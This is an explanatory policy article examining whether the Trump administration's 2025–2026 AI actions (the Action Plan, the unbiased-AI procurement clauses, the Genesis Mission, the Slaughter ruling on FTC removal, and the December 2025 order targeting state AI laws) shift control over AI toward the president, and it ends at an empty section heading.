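# How the Trump administration's AI actions shift control toward the executive branch

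## What a president can do by order, and what the AI Action Plan set out

Companies, Congress, the states and the president share power over artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google design and train the systems. Congress passes federal statutes and controls federal money, the states pass their own laws, and the president directs the agencies that carry out federal law. Between July and December 2025, President Donald Trump's administration took three actions on AI that concern all of them. These actions raise the question of whether the president gained more control over how companies build AI and how governments regulate it.

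The administration lists its AI orders by date on its AI.gov page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. In sequence, the three actions were:

- **July 23, 2025.** The White House published the AI Action Plan, a long set of recommendations to federal agencies. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on AI purchasing, data centre permits and technology exports.
- **November 24, 2025.** Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to apply AI to science.
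- **December 11, 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws (the December 2025 order).

### Orders, statutes and independent agencies

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It is not a statute, and it cannot give the president powers that the Constitution or Congress has not granted. It directs officials in how to use powers they already have, such as which lawsuits to file, which rules to reconsider, and which products to buy. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. Modern orders include this limit in their closing lines. Trump's July 2025 order on AI purchasing, Executive Order 14319, applies only "consistent with applicable law and subject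 to the availability of appropriations" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025).

An executive order therefore cannot directly override state AI laws. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption, but that law normally has to be a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. Congress has not passed a statute that generally preempts state AI laws, despite attempts in 2025. Executive power over federal grants is similarly limited, because Congress appropriates the money and sets the terms, and agencies have discretion only within those terms. A state or company that thinks an agency has overstepped can sue, and a court then decides whether the agency has the authority it claims.

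Congress gave two agencies with a large bearing on AI some independence from the White House. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcast and internet communications. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* explains that the FTC typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. The FTC's founding law let a president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a president could not fire a commissioner merely for disagreeing about an investigation. The FCC always had weaker protection. The Communications Act of 1934 has no such removal clause, and the agency's independence rested on fixed terms, a limit on how many members could come from one party, and custom.

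In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct. He wrote to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld limits on removing FTC commissioners. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with Trump 6–3 and overruled the precedent.

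According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, so anyone who wields part of it must answer to the president and be removable at will. The 1935 Court had classed the FTC's work as quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. The 2026 majority classed all of it as executive, including writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal by the president and that independent agencies date back to 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt, since the Court had upheld its governors' removal protection the same day.

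The judgment covers only FTC commissioners. But the FCC also writes binding rules, and its statute has no clause protecting commissioners from removal, so a dismissed FCC commissioner would have very few grounds left to challenge the dismissal.

Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that Trump welcomed the ruling as "greatly increasing Presidential Power". The ruling does increase that power by giving presidents control of the FTC, but it leaves the agency's statutory powers unchanged. A president can now press the commissioners to open or drop a case against an AI company and replace those who refuse, but he cannot have them preempt a state law unless Congress has authorised the agency to do so. Congress could respond, for instance by taking powers back or by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for major decisions.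 Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that shrank his own power, so Congress would need enough votes to override him. He and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers had it known that presidents would control them.

### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan came eleven months before that ruling. The administration's main reason for it was international competition. In his statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. David Sacks, his AI adviser at the time, described a race that the country must win to remain the leading economic and military power, Construction Dive reported. According to the AI.gov page, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards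 and reap the economic and security benefits. If that is so, any state or federal rule that slows American companies harms national security. The plan accordingly calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", referring to both state and federal bureaucracy. This is an argument for fewer rules, but not for having the president, rather than Congress, remove them.

The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data-centre permits, the electricity grid and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, includes exports to allies and export controls against rivals. Each pillar lists "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, advised clients that the plan is not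 formally binding and requires nothing of agencies or companies, whereas the three orders issued the same day do bind agencies.

Six of the plan's recommendations directly concern who controls AI. They are often worded more carefully than the headlines were, as the full text in the policy database AGORA shows (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)).

Under the plan, the White House Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies that have discretionary AI-related funding, so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when they award money and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The proposal excludes money that Congress distributes by fixed formula, and it applies only as far as existing law allows. The plan also says it is not meant to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". But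 it does not define "prudent" or "unduly restrictive", and "may hinder" is an easy test to meet. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, complained that states could not tell which funds were at risk, TechTarget reported. That uncertainty could help the administration if legislators drop bills rather than risk losing money. The December 2025 order took up the same idea and also provided for lawsuits against states.

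The recommendation on the FCC is milder, asking the agency to "evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere" with its duties under the Communications Act. Preempting a state law would be a separate step, and the FCC would need to find authority for it in a statute about communications. The plan goes further with the FTC. It calls for a review of all investigations begun under President Joe Biden, so that none advances theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", and for efforts to modify or set aside past orders and settlements that do. The FTC's independence was still before the courts when the plan was published in July 2025, but since *Slaughter* the president has had the means to enforce these instructions.

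The plan proposes that the government test frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would lead the testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan does not require developers to obtain a licence or submit their models, and it does not give the government power to block a release. By August 2026, White House officials were describing security reviews that would cover closed models but not open ones, which anyone can download, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

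The plan's passage on emergencies sounds the most forceful, but it also depends on companies' consent. In it, the administration asks the Defense Department to prioritize agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". Companies that signed would be bound by their contracts, but the administration claims no power in the plan to commandeer other companies' computers.

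### From a recommendation to a contract clause

The sixth recommendation, on purchasing, came closest to being put into practice. The plan called for the government to contract only with developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) who "ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Read literally, this would bar a company from contracts because of one biased product. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed the same day, is narrower. It allows agencies to buy only those LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles".

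Trump's stated reason was accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and it blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for such distortions. It says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models in the private market work, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle without removing such judgments if it discloses them, for example by handing over the system prompt, the standing instructions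 that a developer gives a model.

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies must require four things from every LLM vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints about biased output. They had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. Agencies may ask for more where the use calls for it, including the results of bias tests and the kinds of output that a model's filters block. They may also ask about any change that a vendor made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", which covers California and Colorado as well as the European Union. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

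The effect on a supplier depends on the clause each agency writes. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a demanding one. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra charge, by adjusting the model if necessary. If the contractor does not do so in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend use and record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation. The clause binds subcontractors at every tier.

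The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that much of the government buys through, first proposed terms that were just as strict, then softened them. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the first two drafts of GSA's clause. The March 2026 draft gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped both terms in June but tightened the neutrality term, requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than make "commercial efforts" to comply. Companies objected, including Palantir, a data analytics contractor, which urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to issue it for the whole government.

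The version of GSA's clause that took effect on October 19, 2026 calls only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a rejected system at 25% of the order. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. GSA put the clause into force as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking. The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo that calls compliance mandatory but offers templates that each component may adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

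Terms like these can affect people who never deal with the government, because training a frontier model is expensive and a developer usually sells the same underlying model to everyone. GSA's clause covers how the contractor will "design, train, and configure" the LLM. If a developer complies by changing the training, every customer receives the changed model. The developer may instead write a separate system prompt for federal users, which costs little and leaves the public version unchanged. The Energy Department's clause accepts either approach, and a company whose customers hold many political views has good reason to choose the separate prompt. The clearest sign of wider influence would be a company retraining its public model to keep a federal contract, but neither Will nor Harper reports a case of this.

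These clauses bind only developers that sell to the government, and the heaviest penalty is losing federal business and paying some of the costs of removal. OMB's requirements do not extend to models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, or to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. The Energy Department's clause also excludes, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, on which the Genesis Mission depends.

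## The Genesis Mission and federal leverage over AI companies

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories house supercomputers, scientific instruments and decades of research data. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which directs the department to connect these resources into one system and use AI to speed up research. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), the text of the order, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

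The government owned the plants that made those bombs and controlled their output, but private companies own the most capable AI models. It is therefore unclear whether the mission gives the government any control over those models, or only more computing power and better bargaining terms.

### What the order requires

In the Genesis Mission order, Trump cites his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, but no specific statute. His instructions are to federal officials and are subject to the usual legal and budget limits.

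The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership". He coordinates the participating agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, and issues guidance to keep the mission in line with national objectives. Energy Secretary Chris Wright runs the mission inside his department. He chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, to lead it, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). By October 2026 the mission included more than a dozen agencies (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The arrangement gives the White House more say over research across the government, but Kratsios cannot use it to move money that Congress has assigned elsewhere.

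Wright's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform. It combines the laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use the data to train foundation models, large models that they can adapt to many tasks within a field such as chemistry or fusion. AI agents would then propose hypotheses, run simulations and direct automated experiments. The order sets five main deadlines for the secretary:

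- **60 days (January 23, 2026):** send Kratsios a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges.
- **90 days (February 22):** identify the computing, storage and networking available to the mission, including from industry.
- **120 days (March 24):** choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies.
- **240 days (July 22):** review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments.
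- **270 days (August 21):** "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge.

The department published 26 challenges in mid-February, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). That was about three weeks after the 60-day deadline, which applied to sending Kratsios the list, not to publishing it. The next three deadlines cover internal inventories and reviews that the order does not require the department to publish, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether officials finished them on time.

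The department showed the platform on July 22, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video, shown after several delays and false starts. In the video, a researcher signs in once, picks a commercial or government model through a "Model Access Gateway" and starts work without waiting for a purchase contract. Some in the audience were disappointed not to see a live system, and one laboratory director spoke of using the platform "as it emerges". The department arguably met the deadline, since the order directs the secretary only to "seek" a demonstration. But a video is weaker evidence that the platform works than a research team using it on one of the 26 challenges would be.

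### Who pays for it

The mission began with funds that Congress had already provided. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million in awards, drawn from that year's tax law and other appropriations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Most of the money went to the national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025).

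In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for research teams. By July it had chosen 278 teams from thousands of applications and allocated $250 million, FedScoop reported. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. The total reached 297 projects in October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

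Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. These commitments are choices about how to use research budgets, not new appropriations. The distinction matters to scientists who fear that Genesis will take money from other work. In an interview with Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reported that Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, argued that Genesis should be one part of a wider federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

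Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that for the Genesis Mission to last, Congress must appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law codifying the mission. Without such a law, a later president could end it by signing another order.

### What AI companies give and get

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

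These memorandums commit the companies to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path to possible later agreements. Before the mission began, OpenAI had installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the nuclear weapons laboratories. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reported that Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its research tools.

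In February 2026 the Department of Energy added a consortium that gives members a single point of contact for offering resources and joining working groups. By July its members had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits, model access, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). On October 8 the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The other six partners pledged the remaining $400 million.

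The October pledges are about eight times the size of the department's $293 million competition, but the two sums are not equivalent because a credit buys scientists computing time at the seller's prices. The companies also sell that time to paying customers, and Constantin notes that nobody has explained how they will reserve capacity for researchers.

In return, companies get expert users and feedback. Before the mission began, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems from their own fields, and OpenAI says their feedback helps shape future systems. Companies can also win federal money through the department's competition, which required large teams to include a private partner. Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits among the first 278 winning teams.

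Trump's order left the detailed terms for partners to the Department of Energy. The secretary must write standard agreements, set rules on who owns and may sell inventions (including those from AI-directed experiments), protect trade secrets, and vet everyone who gets access. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the resulting terms for teams that win project money. These contracts rest on a power Congress gave the department to make research deals outside the usual purchasing and grant rules.

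- **Access and vetting.** Foreign organisations need a waiver to take part, and participants may not be under the ownership or control of a "Foreign Country of Concern". Key researchers must disclose their other funding and foreign ties.
- **Security.** Teams must do the work in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. If officials find a security risk, they can exclude a person, restrict data, take back a payment or end the agreement. The team cannot appeal the result of the security review.
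- **Intellectual property.** Each agreement includes either open or proprietary data terms, and either the standard federal patent clause or a simplified one. Team members divide their rights among themselves in a separate agreement.
- **Payment.** The department pays as teams reach agreed milestones, and decides after six months whether a project continues.

These terms give officials considerable control over a funded project. They do not apply to a company merely because it signed a memorandum or donated credits.

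### Testing the Manhattan Project comparison

The comparison best fits the mission's organisation. A single department is bringing together laboratories, money and outside experts behind goals that the White House helps set. The government also brings things AI companies want, including unusual datasets, experimental facilities and scientists who can judge whether a model's answer is right. If the platform produces strong scientific models of its own, the department will depend less on any one supplier. The department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

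The comparison does not extend to control over AI companies. The order requires participating agencies to use the platform, but it does not require any AI company to join, share its model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or change a release date. The department also has limited bargaining power because it relies on companies for much of what makes the platform useful, including chips, cloud computing and the frontier models behind the gateway. It could drop one supplier fairly easily, since several compete, but it could not drop them all.

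### Later levers over AI companies

In 2026 the administration added measures aimed more directly at companies. On June 2 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that directs the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test for models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers of models that reach the test's threshold may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials who find a danger can warn the developer but cannot use the order to block the model. Several bills before Congress would create a power to block models.

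Trump's order of September 29 mainly makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Heads of technology companies signed a separate, voluntary accord. The Energy Department was using the new term in its Genesis announcements by October 8.

The FTC can legally compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety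 probe*, and Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models. The subpoenas use the FTC's existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, and the president can now steer the agency because of *Slaughter*.

The Defense Department wanted contract terms that would let it use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department relied on two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which allow officials to exclude suppliers on security grounds. Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's directive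 and the designation under section 3252. But on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case.

The levers differ most in what happens to a company that says no:

| Lever | Does it bind the company? | What refusal can cost | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis memorandum | No, it mainly sets up cooperation | Closer access to laboratories and later projects | Little for a court to review |
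| Genesis project award | Yes, once the company signs | The award, or repayment after a serious security problem | The department, with no appeal of security reviews |
| June 2026 model review | No | No legal penalty, but possibly goodwill | Little for a court to review unless an agency penalises refusal |
| September 2026 accord | No, it is voluntary | No legal penalty, but possibly goodwill | Little for a court to review |
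| FTC subpoena | Yes, through a court order | A court fight, and contempt penalties for defying an order | The FTC first, then federal courts |
| Supply-chain designation | Yes, it restricts federal sales | Military contracts and some contractors' business | Federal courts |

### Can a company refuse?

A company can turn down most of these requests without legal penalty, but the government that asks for early access to a model also buys models, investigates their makers and decides many other questions that matter to them. Microsoft, for example, had signed a Genesis memorandum, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was a guest of honour at the October 8 science summit. Hours before the summit, Constantin reported, the vice president and the labor secretary had suspended Microsoft from a programme for sponsoring foreign staff for permanent residency. They cited alleged fraud, not AI policy,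 but an executive who watches this happen may still hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from the White House. Courts offer limited protection against that kind of pressure, because a company that gives in early has no penalty to challenge.

Companies still decide what to build and when to release it. None of these measures lets an official order a company to train a model or withhold one from the public. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, took the government to court and won at least a temporary ruling. In October it was among the largest donors to Genesis, so its dispute with one department had not excluded it from another department's programme. Its pledge could also be read as an effort to repair relations with the administration, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford either the lawsuit or the donation.

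The pressure is therefore strongest on companies that rely on federal contracts, and the Anthropic case shows that officials are willing to use it. It is weaker on releases to the general public, where the June order leaves the final decision with the developer.

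## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The order Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws, or make them costly to keep, until Congress passes a national standard. It does not itself preempt any state law. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons: fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; some state laws push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

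Only the second and third complaints point to possible legal claims. The first is an argument for a new statute.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt, or that are "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. To win in court, it must show more than a conflict between a state law and the president's policy.

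The interstate commerce argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a court doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, concluded that this argument would probably fail against the best-known state laws. The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. In Bullock's reading, a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. Even supporters of the argument usually accept that the state AI laws they oppose do not do this.

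The administration's best answer is *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can strike down a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI proposals fail this test because they burden developers nationwide and are unlikely to make residents much safer. *Ross* did not overrule *Pike*, and six of the nine justices in *Ross* wanted to keep *Pike*'s balancing test.

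Bullock replies that *Pike* concerned an Arizona requirement to pack cantaloupes inside the state, which served only to help local growers. The Court distinguished that requirement from safety laws, where it had long accepted local regulation. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, a judge would have to reject the legislature's view of the law's benefits. Bullock's argument is strongest for laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, since these requirements cost large developers relatively little. A law that required expensive changes to a model sold nationwide, or exempted the state's own companies, would be easier to challenge.

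The second ground offers little basis for a challenge because few federal regulations deal with AI. Bullock adds that companies could bring such challenges themselves, but that he knew of none against the most prominent state laws as of December 2025.

### The list of "onerous" laws

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones, a term the order does not define. At a minimum, the department must identify laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It may also name state laws it considers good for innovation.

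The disclosure category could cover California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to create safety protocols. A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name, but Trump signed a version without that passage. Bullock took the change as a sign that the law was a less certain target, though still a likely one.

Accounts differ on whether Commerce published its list. Some trackers of the order record it as published, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had neither completed nor announced three steps due on March 11, including the list. The Axios account fits better with later events, because in late June Commerce officials still had not decided on the broadband notice that was supposed to use the list. It is unclear whether the department has published one since.

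The delay held up other parts of the order. The funding condition applies to states with listed laws, and the FCC's deadline to act is counted from the day Commerce publishes the list. The Justice Department does not need to wait, because the order lets it sue over laws that are not on the list.

### Broadband money: a worked example

In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme. *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) explains that Congress fixed each state's share by formula, and NTIA reviews how the state plans to spend it. In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the rules to cut construction costs and withdrew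 approval for other uses, such as digital literacy classes. That left more than $21 billion of non-deployment funds, money not needed to build networks. The order directs NTIA to make states with listed laws ineligible for those funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

West Virginia shows what a state could lose. McGrail puts its non-deployment money at about 2.8% of a $20.4 billion state budget, or roughly $570 million. If West Virginia had an AI law that the administration disliked, it would lose the money only after several steps:

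1. Commerce publishes its evaluation and lists the law as onerous.
2. NTIA issues a policy notice making states with listed laws ineligible.
3. NTIA applies the notice to West Virginia and refuses to release its money. The state could try to avoid this by repealing or changing the law.
4. West Virginia sues, and the courts either uphold the refusal or order NTIA to reconsider.

Suing over the list alone would probably be too early, since it takes no money away. The state would have a stronger case for suing after the notice or the refusal, but the BEAD statute makes such suits unusually difficult. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that states normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. It also sends challenges to the federal district court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

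West Virginia could reply that these limits protect only decisions made under the BEAD statute, and that NTIA acted outside it. McGrail notes that courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances, but that they are more reluctant to block constitutional claims.

If a court reached the central question, the administration would cite NTIA's power to decide whether a state's plan is "in the public interest" and serves the programme's purposes. It would argue that AI services create demand for fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI make federally funded networks less valuable. McGrail, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, thinks the states have the better reading. The statute directs NTIA to judge spending plans, and it sends money that a state fails to use to other states under the same formula. A power to withhold a state's share over unrelated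 laws would override that formula. By the administration's reasoning, NTIA could also withhold broadband money over a state's cryptocurrency rules, because cryptocurrency services use the internet too.

McGrail also relies on the Supreme Court's requirement that an agency have clear authority from Congress when it claims power over a major national question or attaches conditions to state funding, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

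Bullock finds it plausible that the funding condition would be unconstitutionally coercive. McGrail doubts it, because states stood to lose more than 10% of their budgets in the 2012 case where the Supreme Court found a funding threat coercive. West Virginia's one-time loss would be far smaller, so the state's argument about what Congress authorised looks stronger than its argument about coercion.

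States can take some encouragement from a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Rhode Island rejected the Transportation Department's attempt to require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. But that programme lacked BEAD's special restrictions on lawsuits, and Bullock warns that a state could win in court and still wait years for its money.

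NTIA was late with the second step. StateScoop (2026) reported that the agency postponed its guidance shortly before the March deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later expected to have a plan within two months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that by June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, was still telling a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition. The delay affected every state waiting to spend non-deployment money, even those without AI laws the administration opposed.

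### Other federal grants

The order also directs agencies to review their discretionary grants and determine whether they can make them conditional on a state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The state would not have to repeal the law, but residents would lose its protection during that period.

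The sums could be much larger than BEAD's. Bullock estimates that Washington gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year in grants, more than a quarter of it discretionary. But each programme has its own statute, and some give agencies far more freedom than others, so the administration would probably have to defend the condition programme by programme. The order sets no deadline for this review.

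### The FCC and FTC proceedings

The order directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace disclosure rules in California and New York, but the FCC gets its authority from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services, and AI models are not telecommunications services. Bullock notes that even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, called an attempt to use the act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less willing to let agencies expand their power through new readings of old statutes.

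The FTC has moved further, proposing a policy statement by a 2–0 vote on July 1, 2026, almost four months after its deadline. It took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026) and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect that their systems will try to answer accurately. It concludes that a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal deceives its users, and that a state law cannot require it to do so. Under this reasoning, a factual error caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception, though a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often such errors occur.

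This argument has a gap, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its model is designed to do. If a disclosure prevents deception, the company can often obey both the state law and the FTC Act. Bullock also points out that Colorado's original law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful, and that nothing in it appeared to require an untruthful answer. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

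A state law can be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal law, even where a company could obey both. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the FTC could use this rule against Colorado's law by arguing that the law pressures developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would still have to accept the FTC's broad idea of distortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place.

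A policy statement cannot normally preempt a law, but the FTC's could still change how companies behave. Under the proposal, a company that secretly alters its model's answers to comply with a state law could not use that law as a defence in an FTC case. To avoid such a case, a developer might comply less fully with the state law or add prominent disclosures.

### The proposal to Congress

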